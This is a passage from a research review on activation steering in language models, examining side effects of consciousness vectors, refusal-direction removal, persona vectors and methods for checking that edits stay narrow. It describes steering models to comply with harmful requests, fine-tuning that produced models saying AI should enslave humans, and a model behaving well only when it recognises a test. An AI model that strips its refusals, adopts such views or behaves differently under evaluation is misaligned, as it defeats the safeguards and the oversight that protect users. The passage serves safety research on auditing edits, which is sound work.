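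The safety and mind-attribution vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.17 before instruction tuning and −0.34 afterwards, so half of the opposition between them was already present. Instruction tuning teaches a model more than safety, including how to hold a conversation, so this comparison cannot show which part of the training widened the angle. At layer 14, where the researchers added the consciousness vector, the angle between the safety and consciousness vectors widened only from 96° to 99°.

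The very small p-values also deserve caution. The tests treat the 32 layers as separate observations, but each layer mostly passes on the running sum from the one before, and all 32 belong to one model. Kim and colleagues left out the Gemma models because they did not have the pretrained versions. Google has published those versions, so other researchers could repeat the analysis on Gemma.

### The placebo questions

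The subjects of the questions do not alone explain why mind attribution opposes safety. Robots and chatbots often appear in text about AI risks, so Kim and colleagues tested whether mentioning them was enough to produce the effect. They kept the subjects but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, asking about a robot's durability instead of its consciousness, and a cheetah's speed instead of its emotions. The resulting direction showed no significant shift relative to safety (+0.036, with a margin of ±0.057).

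The placebo may also rule out similar wording, a simpler possible cause of the ten-degree change. Refusals and denials use similar words ("I can't help with that", "I don't think so"), as do compliance and affirmation. This similarity alone would put the mind-attribution direction more than 90° from the safety direction, whatever the questions were about. If the placebo replies also affirm and deny, as a matched control requires, they contain the same contrast in wording. Wording could then account for some of the angle, but probably not for the ten-degree change. The Theory of Mind direction is a weaker control for wording, because a correct answer about a story can be either yes or no.

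But the obvious answer to the placebo questions is yes, whereas instruction-tuned models often deny that robots or oceans have minds. Instruction tuning may therefore have changed how the model represents any claim it normally denies. Asking whether a robot has a liver or a mountain has lungs would test this, because those claims are implausible but don't concern minds.

### How far a push of 2.5 should reach

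The consciousness and mind-attribution directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.26. Kim and colleagues do not say which layer this figure describes. If it holds at layer 14, steering Llama-3-8B with a coefficient of 2.5 moves its activations along the mind-attribution direction by

2.5 × 0.26 = 0.65

If ratings rose in proportion to movement along the matching direction, the model's ratings of other minds should rise about a quarter as much as its rating of its own consciousness. Its rating of its own consciousness rose by 2.27 points, so its ratings of other minds should have risen by about 0.6. In the published averages for Llama-3-8B, they rose much more.

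| What the model rated | Before steering | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4.84 | 2.30 |
| Its own consciousness | 5.34 | 2.27 |
| Chatbots | 5.65 | 1.55 |
| Natural things | 5.73 | 1.59 |
| Animals | 6.23 | 1.12 |
| Humans | 6.91 | 0.67 |

Overlap could still explain the rise for technology if those ratings rose 3.5 points per unit of movement along their direction, about four times the 0.9 for the self-rating. The researchers did not steer along this mind-attribution direction, so nobody has measured that sensitivity. Even if it were that high, overlap would not explain why ratings of technology rose twice as much as ratings of animals, since one direction covers both. The rises fit better with all answers being pulled toward one level.

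Overlap at one layer does not establish why the answers move together, because most of the push is at right angles to the mind-attribution direction. A push of 2.5 that moves the activation 0.65 along that direction also moves it √(2.5² − 0.65²) ≈ 2.41 at right angles to it. Later layers, and the reasoning the model writes before its rating, can turn any of that movement into a different answer about robots.

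Researchers could distinguish between these routes by splitting the consciousness vector into its two parts and steering with each alone. If the part at right angles still raised ratings of technology, direct overlap could not be the main cause.

### Too many features for the space

Even unrelated subjects might overlap because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store three features there by placing them 120° apart. Each pair then has a cosine similarity of −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn arrangements of this kind.

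Features overlap less in a large model. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude. A push of 2.5 along one feature's direction would move an unrelated feature by about 0.04, equally likely up or down.

The survey results look very different from what random crowding would produce. All 13 supernatural items rose under steering, which would happen once in 8,192 tries if each were an independent coin flip. The items aren't independent, but random crowding doesn't explain why related items would move the same way. Crowding should also make a random vector disturb unrelated features about as much as a chosen one does, but random directions had far less effect in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Ong and colleagues.

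Superposition may therefore add small, scattered side effects, but it is a poor explanation for large shifts in one direction. The similarity of 0.26 between the consciousness and mind-attribution directions is about 16 times what would be expected by chance, so it presumably reflects some relation between the two sets of examples. Training text can create such relations. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, and suggests that this is because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy.

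### Separating personality traits

If overlap caused the side effects, removing it should stop them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model toward and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect on a trait is the difference between its rating when the model is steered toward the target trait and its rating when the model is steered away.

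They then repeated the experiment with altered directions. Their strictest method rotates all five directions until they are at right angles to one another. The table averages their published results over the five steered traits, using the size of each side effect regardless of its sign.

| Average effect (points) | Llama, original directions | Llama, right angles | Mistral, original directions | Mistral, right angles |
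|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| On the most affected other trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The largest side effects shrank by only about 7% in Llama and 14% in Mistral, and they stayed about as large as the intended effects. Replies were also less fluent than in the group's earlier work, which used unaltered directions.

But this method does not remove all the overlap that might matter. Suppose two trait directions are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Turning each one 15° away from the other puts them at right angles. Each new direction is then 75° from the other trait's original direction, a cosine similarity of 0.26. If the original directions match how the model represents the traits better than the new ones do, about half the overlap remains.

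Another of the methods gives a cleaner test by taking the traits in order and removing from each direction everything that lies along the earlier ones. In any pair, the later trait's new direction has no overlap with the earlier trait's original direction, so at least one of the pair's two side effects must occur without overlap. In Llama, both side effects were at least one point in five of the ten pairs. For example, steering openness changed extraversion by 2.3 points, and steering extraversion changed openness by 2.0. These figures show only the size of each change, because the method also reversed two of the vectors. The results show that traits can interfere strongly even when their directions don't overlap at the point where the researchers add them.

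With all directions at right angles, Llama's remaining side effects look organised: 18 of the 20 fit one pattern, in which the four desirable traits rise together and neuroticism falls. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social dimension. But the judge could also produce this pattern by rating any pleasant reply favourably on every trait, and the researchers did not check its ratings against people's.

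Other experiments found some benefit in separating directions. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that trait vectors trained one after another combined more successfully than vectors trained independently. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also recommends making vectors orthogonal when steering several traits at once, but this did not eliminate interference. The paper attributes the interference between warmth and sycophancy to the training examples, hardly any of which were warm without also being sycophantic, so rotating the vectors cannot separate the two traits.

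Findings also conflict on how much separating the trait directions weakens steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the same group's earlier paper, reports that making the directions strictly perpendicular weakened steering substantially, whereas in the later paper the effects on the steered traits barely changed. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found Big Five directions that were nearly perpendicular to begin with, so how much traits overlap seems to depend on how researchers build the directions.

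### A shared final decision

Two subjects could also influence each other because the model uses the same last step for both, such as choosing between yes and no. Sharma and colleagues studied this with five kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for sexual or copyrighted material. For each kind, they found two directions that captured much of the variation between refusing and complying, removed them, and measured how log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY) changed for every kind.

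| Model | Average overlap (0 to 1) | Effect on the same kind | Average effect on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 |

Removing the directions for one kind of refusal affected the other kinds 91% to 96% as much as the targeted kind. The directions for different kinds overlapped 2.5 times as much in Llama as in Gemma, but the side effects were no larger relative to the effect on the targeted kind. Large side effects occurred mainly where the overlap was high and the kind's directions also lined up closely with those that track the model's final choice to refuse or comply.

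Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues deleted the part of the directions that tracks the final choice. But the directions they removed from the model still contained that part, so the near-equal side effects may come mostly from removing one general decision to refuse.

The consciousness vector could contain a similar component, since it is the difference between affirming and denying. A general push toward yes would be the internal counterpart of an answering style, and it would also fit the survey's tendency for very different questions to end at similar ratings. Kim and colleagues could test this by steering with the direction they already have from their placebo questions. If belief in vampires rose, a general push toward yes could explain at least some of the shift.

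### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The angle analysis also assumes that if a direction separates two kinds of text, the model uses that direction to produce them. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They steered individual attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each retrieve information in their own way, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking.

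Some vectors reliably detected a concept but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had a detection score of 0.97, meaning that a text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a text without it 97% of the time. Yet adding more of this vector made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

Later heads that detect the concept registered more of it after Torop and colleagues added an ordinary vector and less after they added an inverted one. The researchers correctly sorted 81% of 90 vectors into ordinary and inverted using only the sign of this response. When they used the sign to find and reverse vectors that seemed inverted in an established steering method, results improved in 27 of 30 tests.

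The experiment used three strong examples of each type for every model and concept, so it shows that inverted vectors exist in all 15 combinations but not how common they are. It also steered single heads, not the residual stream. Other work suggests that the gap between detection and control extends beyond this setup. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two directions at the same layer that predicted their traits equally well, but only one steered the model.

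The consciousness vector passes this test for its own target, because Kim and colleagues chose it for raising the models' self-ratings. Their mind-attribution and Theory of Mind directions have not been tested this way. They are known only to separate two sets of replies, so a ten-degree change in the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions might change the model's answers a lot or hardly at all.

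### A different speaker

According to the character explanation, a model represents what kind of speaker it is writing as, and many of its answers depend on this. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure changes in a model's character. They prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, and then to avoid it. Subtracting the model's average activations on the second set of replies from those on the first gives a vector for the trait. When they fine-tuned models on various datasets, movement along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much the models' replies came to show that trait.

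Other work points to a few broad dimensions of character. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* looked for separate directions for five traits of an AI agent and mostly found one, which controls whether the model asks the user or acts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared directions for many characters and found that they differed mainly in how much each character resembled the usual AI assistant. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to identify as something else, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

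The denials used to build the consciousness vector include phrases such as "As a large language model", so adding the vector may push the model away from its assistant character. If the model moves toward a mystical character instead, that could explain many of the survey results, since a mystical speaker might well think the wind has intentions, believe in karma and reiki, and feel hopeful about the future.

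This explanation fits the answers imperfectly. Such a speaker has less reason to attribute emotions to a television set, and few mystics believe in vampires as firmly as in hypnotism. It is also easy to invent a character that fits after seeing the answers. A fairer test would be to choose several characters in advance, prompt the unsteered model to answer the whole survey as each of them, and compare the results with the steered answers. If none came close, the explanation would look much weaker.

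A character's effects may also differ between models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built persona vectors for the same list of traits in two open models. One model was hard to steer along personality directions that easily changed the other, and no single layer worked best in every case. Findings about the geometry of Llama-3-8B may therefore not apply to the Gemma models, which showed the largest changes in the survey.

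### Evidence from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). The models also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Models did not behave this way when the user in their training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

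That control supports the character explanation, because the code was equally insecure in both cases and differed only in what it implied about the writer. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it treated the telegraph as a recent invention.

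Kim and colleagues cite both papers to support their claim that concepts inside language models are densely entangled. But the papers' results are mainly changes in behaviour, which do not show how the model stores concepts. A model could store bird names and telegraphs entirely separately and still learn that the writer is a Victorian.

Training also differs from steering in that it favours whatever change best fits a set of examples. Becoming a malicious character may simply be an easy way for a model to fit thousands of examples of hidden insecure code. Steering doesn't select a change in this way. Fine-tuning results can therefore show that a model has learned which answers tend to go together, but not whether a particular vector will move them together, or by how much.

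*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and steers with the average difference. As the title states, steering can also produce broad misalignment, so changing all the weights is not necessary. However, fine-tuning had already changed the model from which the vector was built, so the vector may simply carry over the broad effects of that training. Kim and colleagues built their vector only from replies about consciousness, so its effects on other subjects need a separate explanation.

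## Limiting side effects and checking that an edit stayed narrow

Researchers can check whether an edit stayed narrow without knowing why a model's answers change together. Two common checks are a test of general knowledge and a measure of how much the edit changes the model's behavior on ordinary text. Both can show no problem even when the edit has changed the model's stated beliefs on other subjects.

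### Checks that passed while the answers moved

Kim and colleagues chose a strength for the consciousness vector that lowered MMLU scores by no more than 4 percentage points. This check missed the larger loss of accuracy on HI-ToM. It was even less likely to catch a change in stated belief, because a model can answer questions about law and physics correctly whatever it says about vampires.

For the refusal direction, they measured KL divergence on harmless instructions and rejected any candidate that scored 0.1 or more. They write that a low score ensures the edit is "surgical". The directions they chose scored between 0.010 and 0.060, and removing them left the average MMLU score unchanged. Even so, the edit raised all 13 supernatural ratings.

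The divergence was also a poor predictor of which model would change most. The averages below come from the published results for each model. "Other minds" covers chatbots, technology, natural things and animals.

| Model | KL divergence on harmless prompts | Rise in ratings of its own mind | Rise in ratings of other minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.010 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.059 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
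| Gemma-2-2B | 0.060 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B have almost the same divergence, but ratings of other minds rose nearly five times as much in Gemma-2-2B. A developer who looked only at the divergence would have had no warning of this larger rise, though three models are too few to rule out a weak relationship between the two measures.

The main weakness is the choice of prompts. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and a model can write the same recipe whether or not it says that the ocean is conscious. Averaging also hides large changes on single prompts. Kim and colleagues validated each direction on 32 harmless instructions, so a divergence of 1.9 on one and zero on the other 31 would average 0.059.

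Even a uniform divergence of 0.06 can matter. If a model is evenly split between yes and no, an edit that raises yes from 50% to 67% has a divergence of

0.5 ln(0.5/0.67) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.33) ≈ 0.06

At the limit of 0.1, yes could rise to 71%. On a survey question, that would be a large shift.

### Discarding edits that disturb ordinary text

The filter in SteeringSafety's standard setting uses the same limit of 0.1, again on Alpaca prompts. When Siu and colleagues repeated their search for the best layers and coefficients without the filter, effectiveness rose for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

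So the filter reduces side effects, but partly by weakening the edit itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the methods that add a vector made the model comply with 52% and 58% of the harmful validation requests without the filter, but only 7% and 1% with it. With the two methods that remove a direction, the model complied with 65% and 80% of the requests whether or not the filter was used.

According to the published settings for the three main models, five methods and five goals, the search chose the same layer and coefficient with and without the filter in 57 of 75 combinations. In Gemma-2-2B, the filter never changed the setting of a method that adds a vector, probably because coefficients of up to 3 barely change that model's activations.

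Whether an edit passes also depends on where in the model researchers look. With one of their removal methods, Siu and colleagues found no refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B that they could delete within the limit. Kim and colleagues found one at layer 15 of the same model, with a divergence of 0.060. Siu and colleagues had tried only every second layer, apparently the even-numbered ones. The two groups also used different training prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

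### Steering only when the prompt fits

The other remedy in SteeringSafety limits when the vector is applied, without changing the vector itself. In conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, the software compares the prompt's activations with a "condition vector" and steers only if the cosine similarity passes a threshold. For instance, one method for suppressing refusal in Llama-3.1-8B steered only when the similarity exceeded 0.139. On the calibration prompts, this threshold separated harmful requests from Alpaca instructions almost perfectly.

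Siu and colleagues dropped the KL filter for conditional steering to allow strong edits. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only minor side effects.

It did worse on bias. Siu and colleagues say that bias questions resemble Alpaca prompts, so the gate opens too often. Their calibration scores only partly support this. The scores below are F1 averages over the five methods and three main models. F1 penalises both missed targets and false alarms, and a perfect gate scores 1.

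| Goal | Average F1 of the gate |
|---|---|
| Suppressing refusal | 0.97 |
| Reducing implicit bias | 0.90 |
| Reducing intrinsic hallucination | 0.89 |
| Reducing extrinsic hallucination | 0.83 |

The gates for implicit bias recognised their target better than those for extrinsic hallucination did, although conditional steering worked well for hallucination overall. The explanation fits Gemma-2-2B, where the bias gates averaged 0.80, much better than it fits Llama-3.1-8B, where they averaged 0.97.

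A gate might have learned to recognise the format of the implicit-bias prompts rather than their subject. These prompts are multiple-choice questions, as are several of the benchmark's other tests. A gate that responds to that format would separate bias questions from Alpaca prompts but still open for multiple-choice questions about science or politics. Counting how often each gate opened on each test would show whether this happened.

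Conditional steering sometimes had serious side effects. When Siu and colleagues used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B to stay faithful to supplied passages, the model also became partly willing to answer harmful requests, agreed with far more toxic statements and did worse on commonsense morality. Conditional steering against bias made Qwen-2.5-7B much worse at noticing when a passage contradicted itself.

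A gate could apply a consciousness vector only to questions about the model itself. The model would then answer questions about vampires as usual. That might be enough for a product, but it wouldn't separate the two subjects inside the model. If a user asked about the model's feelings and about ghosts in the same message, the gate would apply the vector to both.

### Choosing the least damaging edit

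A third approach looks for a different edit with the same intended effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called COAST, which fixes how closely the steered activation must line up with the target direction, then finds the activation that meets this requirement and disturbs other features least.

In their notation, h is the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length one. The requirement is d · x = α, where α is the chosen cosine similarity. For any other feature direction f, steering changes the activation's position by f · (x − h). The collateral damage is the average of the squared changes over all other features:

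damage = average of [f · (x − h)]²

This invented example compares two ways to reach α = 0.6 from a starting activation of (0, 1, 0). The target feature is honesty, (1, 0, 0), and the other features are formal tone, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and French, (0, 1, 0).

| Steered activation | Honesty | Change in formal tone | Change in French | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), straight towards the target | 0.6 | +0.36 | −0.20 | 0.17 |
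| (0.6, 0.64, −0.48), around the side | 0.6 | −0.02 | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Both edits produce the same amount of honesty. The second does less total damage, but does so by disturbing French more. If French mattered twice as much as formal tone, the first edit would be better (0.21 against 0.26).

The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, but nobody has a complete list of a model's features to weight. Nguyen and colleagues instead run the model on reference text and record how large its activations are in each direction and which entries occur together. Changes along directions with large activations then count as more damage. COAST starts from the straight path and adjusts the activation in small steps that keep α fixed and lower the damage.

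Researchers tested COAST by steering four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests. They measured side effects on six tests of knowledge and reasoning with 100 questions each. Ordinary vector addition reduced Gemma-2-9B's performance by 10% to 20% when it made the model comply with 30% to 40% of requests. At the same compliance rate, steering with COAST left accuracy up to 20% higher than vector addition did.

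Most of that gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which a simpler method, Slerp, also does. Slerp takes the straight path in the example and does not use the weights. The table shows averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
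| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

On average, COAST gained half a point in compliance and a tenth of a point in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that finer tuning would remove the cases where Slerp did better, but the published results give little reason to think the weights help.

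They also report that accuracy falls as their damage score rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests in Qwen2.5-14B. But they varied the steering strength, and stronger steering raises the damage score and eventually lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate negatively with accuracy. A better test would compare edits of equal strength.

For stated beliefs, the weights could even be harmful. General text may seldom activate the directions that matter for questions about ghosts or the minds of mountains, so the weights would penalize changes to those directions only lightly. COAST could then protect accuracy on knowledge tests by shifting the side effects onto answers about those subjects. Choosing reference text about them might prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test stated beliefs.

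### What an audit of a few behaviours can miss

None of these remedies removes the need to look for side effects, and checking a handful of behaviours is less reassuring than it sounds. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour typically changed about 22 of the 66 others. An auditor who checks five of the 66 at random will find 5 × 22/66 ≈ 1.7 affected behaviours on average. The chance of finding none is

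(44/66) × (43/65) × (42/64) × (41/63) × (40/62) ≈ 0.12

About one audit in eight would therefore report no side effects for an edit that has 22. The risk depends heavily on how widely the edit spreads:

| Steered behaviour in Gemma-3-4B | Other behaviours affected | Chance that five random checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| Taking initiative | 36 | 2% |
| Typical behaviour | 22 | 12% |
| Detecting harmful intent | 9 | 47% |

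Checking 11 behaviours instead of five would reduce the typical risk of missing every side effect to below 1%. But if only one behaviour changed dangerously, it would be much harder to find, and five random checks would miss it 92% of the time.

These figures also assume that each check is perfect and that the auditor chooses subjects at random. Random choice allows the auditor to draw conclusions about the rest from a few results. If five subjects drawn at random from a very long list all show no change, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of the list changed. If 60 subjects show no change, the limit falls to about 5%.

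Researchers test an edited model on subjects for which they have a benchmark or expect a problem. These tests can show that the model's answers on those subjects stayed stable, but there is no formula for extending the result to other subjects. Even a random audit covers only the list of questions it draws from, and nobody has a full list of what a model can be asked.

### Laboratories steering their own models

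Side effects matter for safety audits because auditors may use steering to find out how a model behaves under other conditions. Suppose an auditor suppresses a direction linked to recognising tests, and the model then lies more often. The auditor cannot tell from the lies alone whether the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or whether the edit made it less honest as a side effect.

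The steering studies discussed so far don't show whether laboratories control for side effects when they steer a model in an audit before release. Laboratories report a new model's safety tests in a system card, and none of these studies is one. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's research papers on inserted concepts and emotion vectors. Lindsey's experiments on inserted concepts included controls for side effects. The blackmail test alone doesn't show what else the emotion vectors changed, and an auditor would need to know that before treating the steered model as a guide to the original.

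### A protocol for testing narrowness

The failures in these studies suggest what a better test would include:

1. Choose the questions and the largest acceptable change before steering. Draw some of the subjects at random from a broad list. Accept a result only if its whole confidence interval lies within the limit, since a small test can miss a large change. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many questions.
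2. Repeat everything with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. With 19 of them, a meaningless vector would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift. Add a placebo vector built from yes and no answers on a neutral subject, because random vectors don't contain a general push towards yes.
3. Word half of the items in reverse, and swap the order and labels of the options.
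4. Include unrelated questions about which the unsteered model is as unsure as it is about the target questions.
5. Steer at several strengths and plot each side effect against the intended effect. If a weaker push along the consciousness vector raised self-ratings by 2 points and ratings of technology by 0.2, a narrower edit would be available.
6. Report each model separately, and build more than one vector per model from different halves of the examples. A single vector may have quirks of its own.
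7. Test what the model does as well as what it says. For ratings of animal minds, researchers could repeat the choice between treating a sick human and a sick chimpanzee. They should also let the model write full replies.

This would take fairly little compute. Kim and colleagues used 40 questions about minds, God and the supernatural, and the General Social Survey adds 95. Running all 135 with 19 random vectors at three strengths would take 7,695 single forward passes per model if researchers read the answers from token probabilities. By comparison, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 full replies per model. The reverse-worded items would roughly double the number of passes, and researchers could generate the slower sampled replies only for the questions whose answers shifted most.
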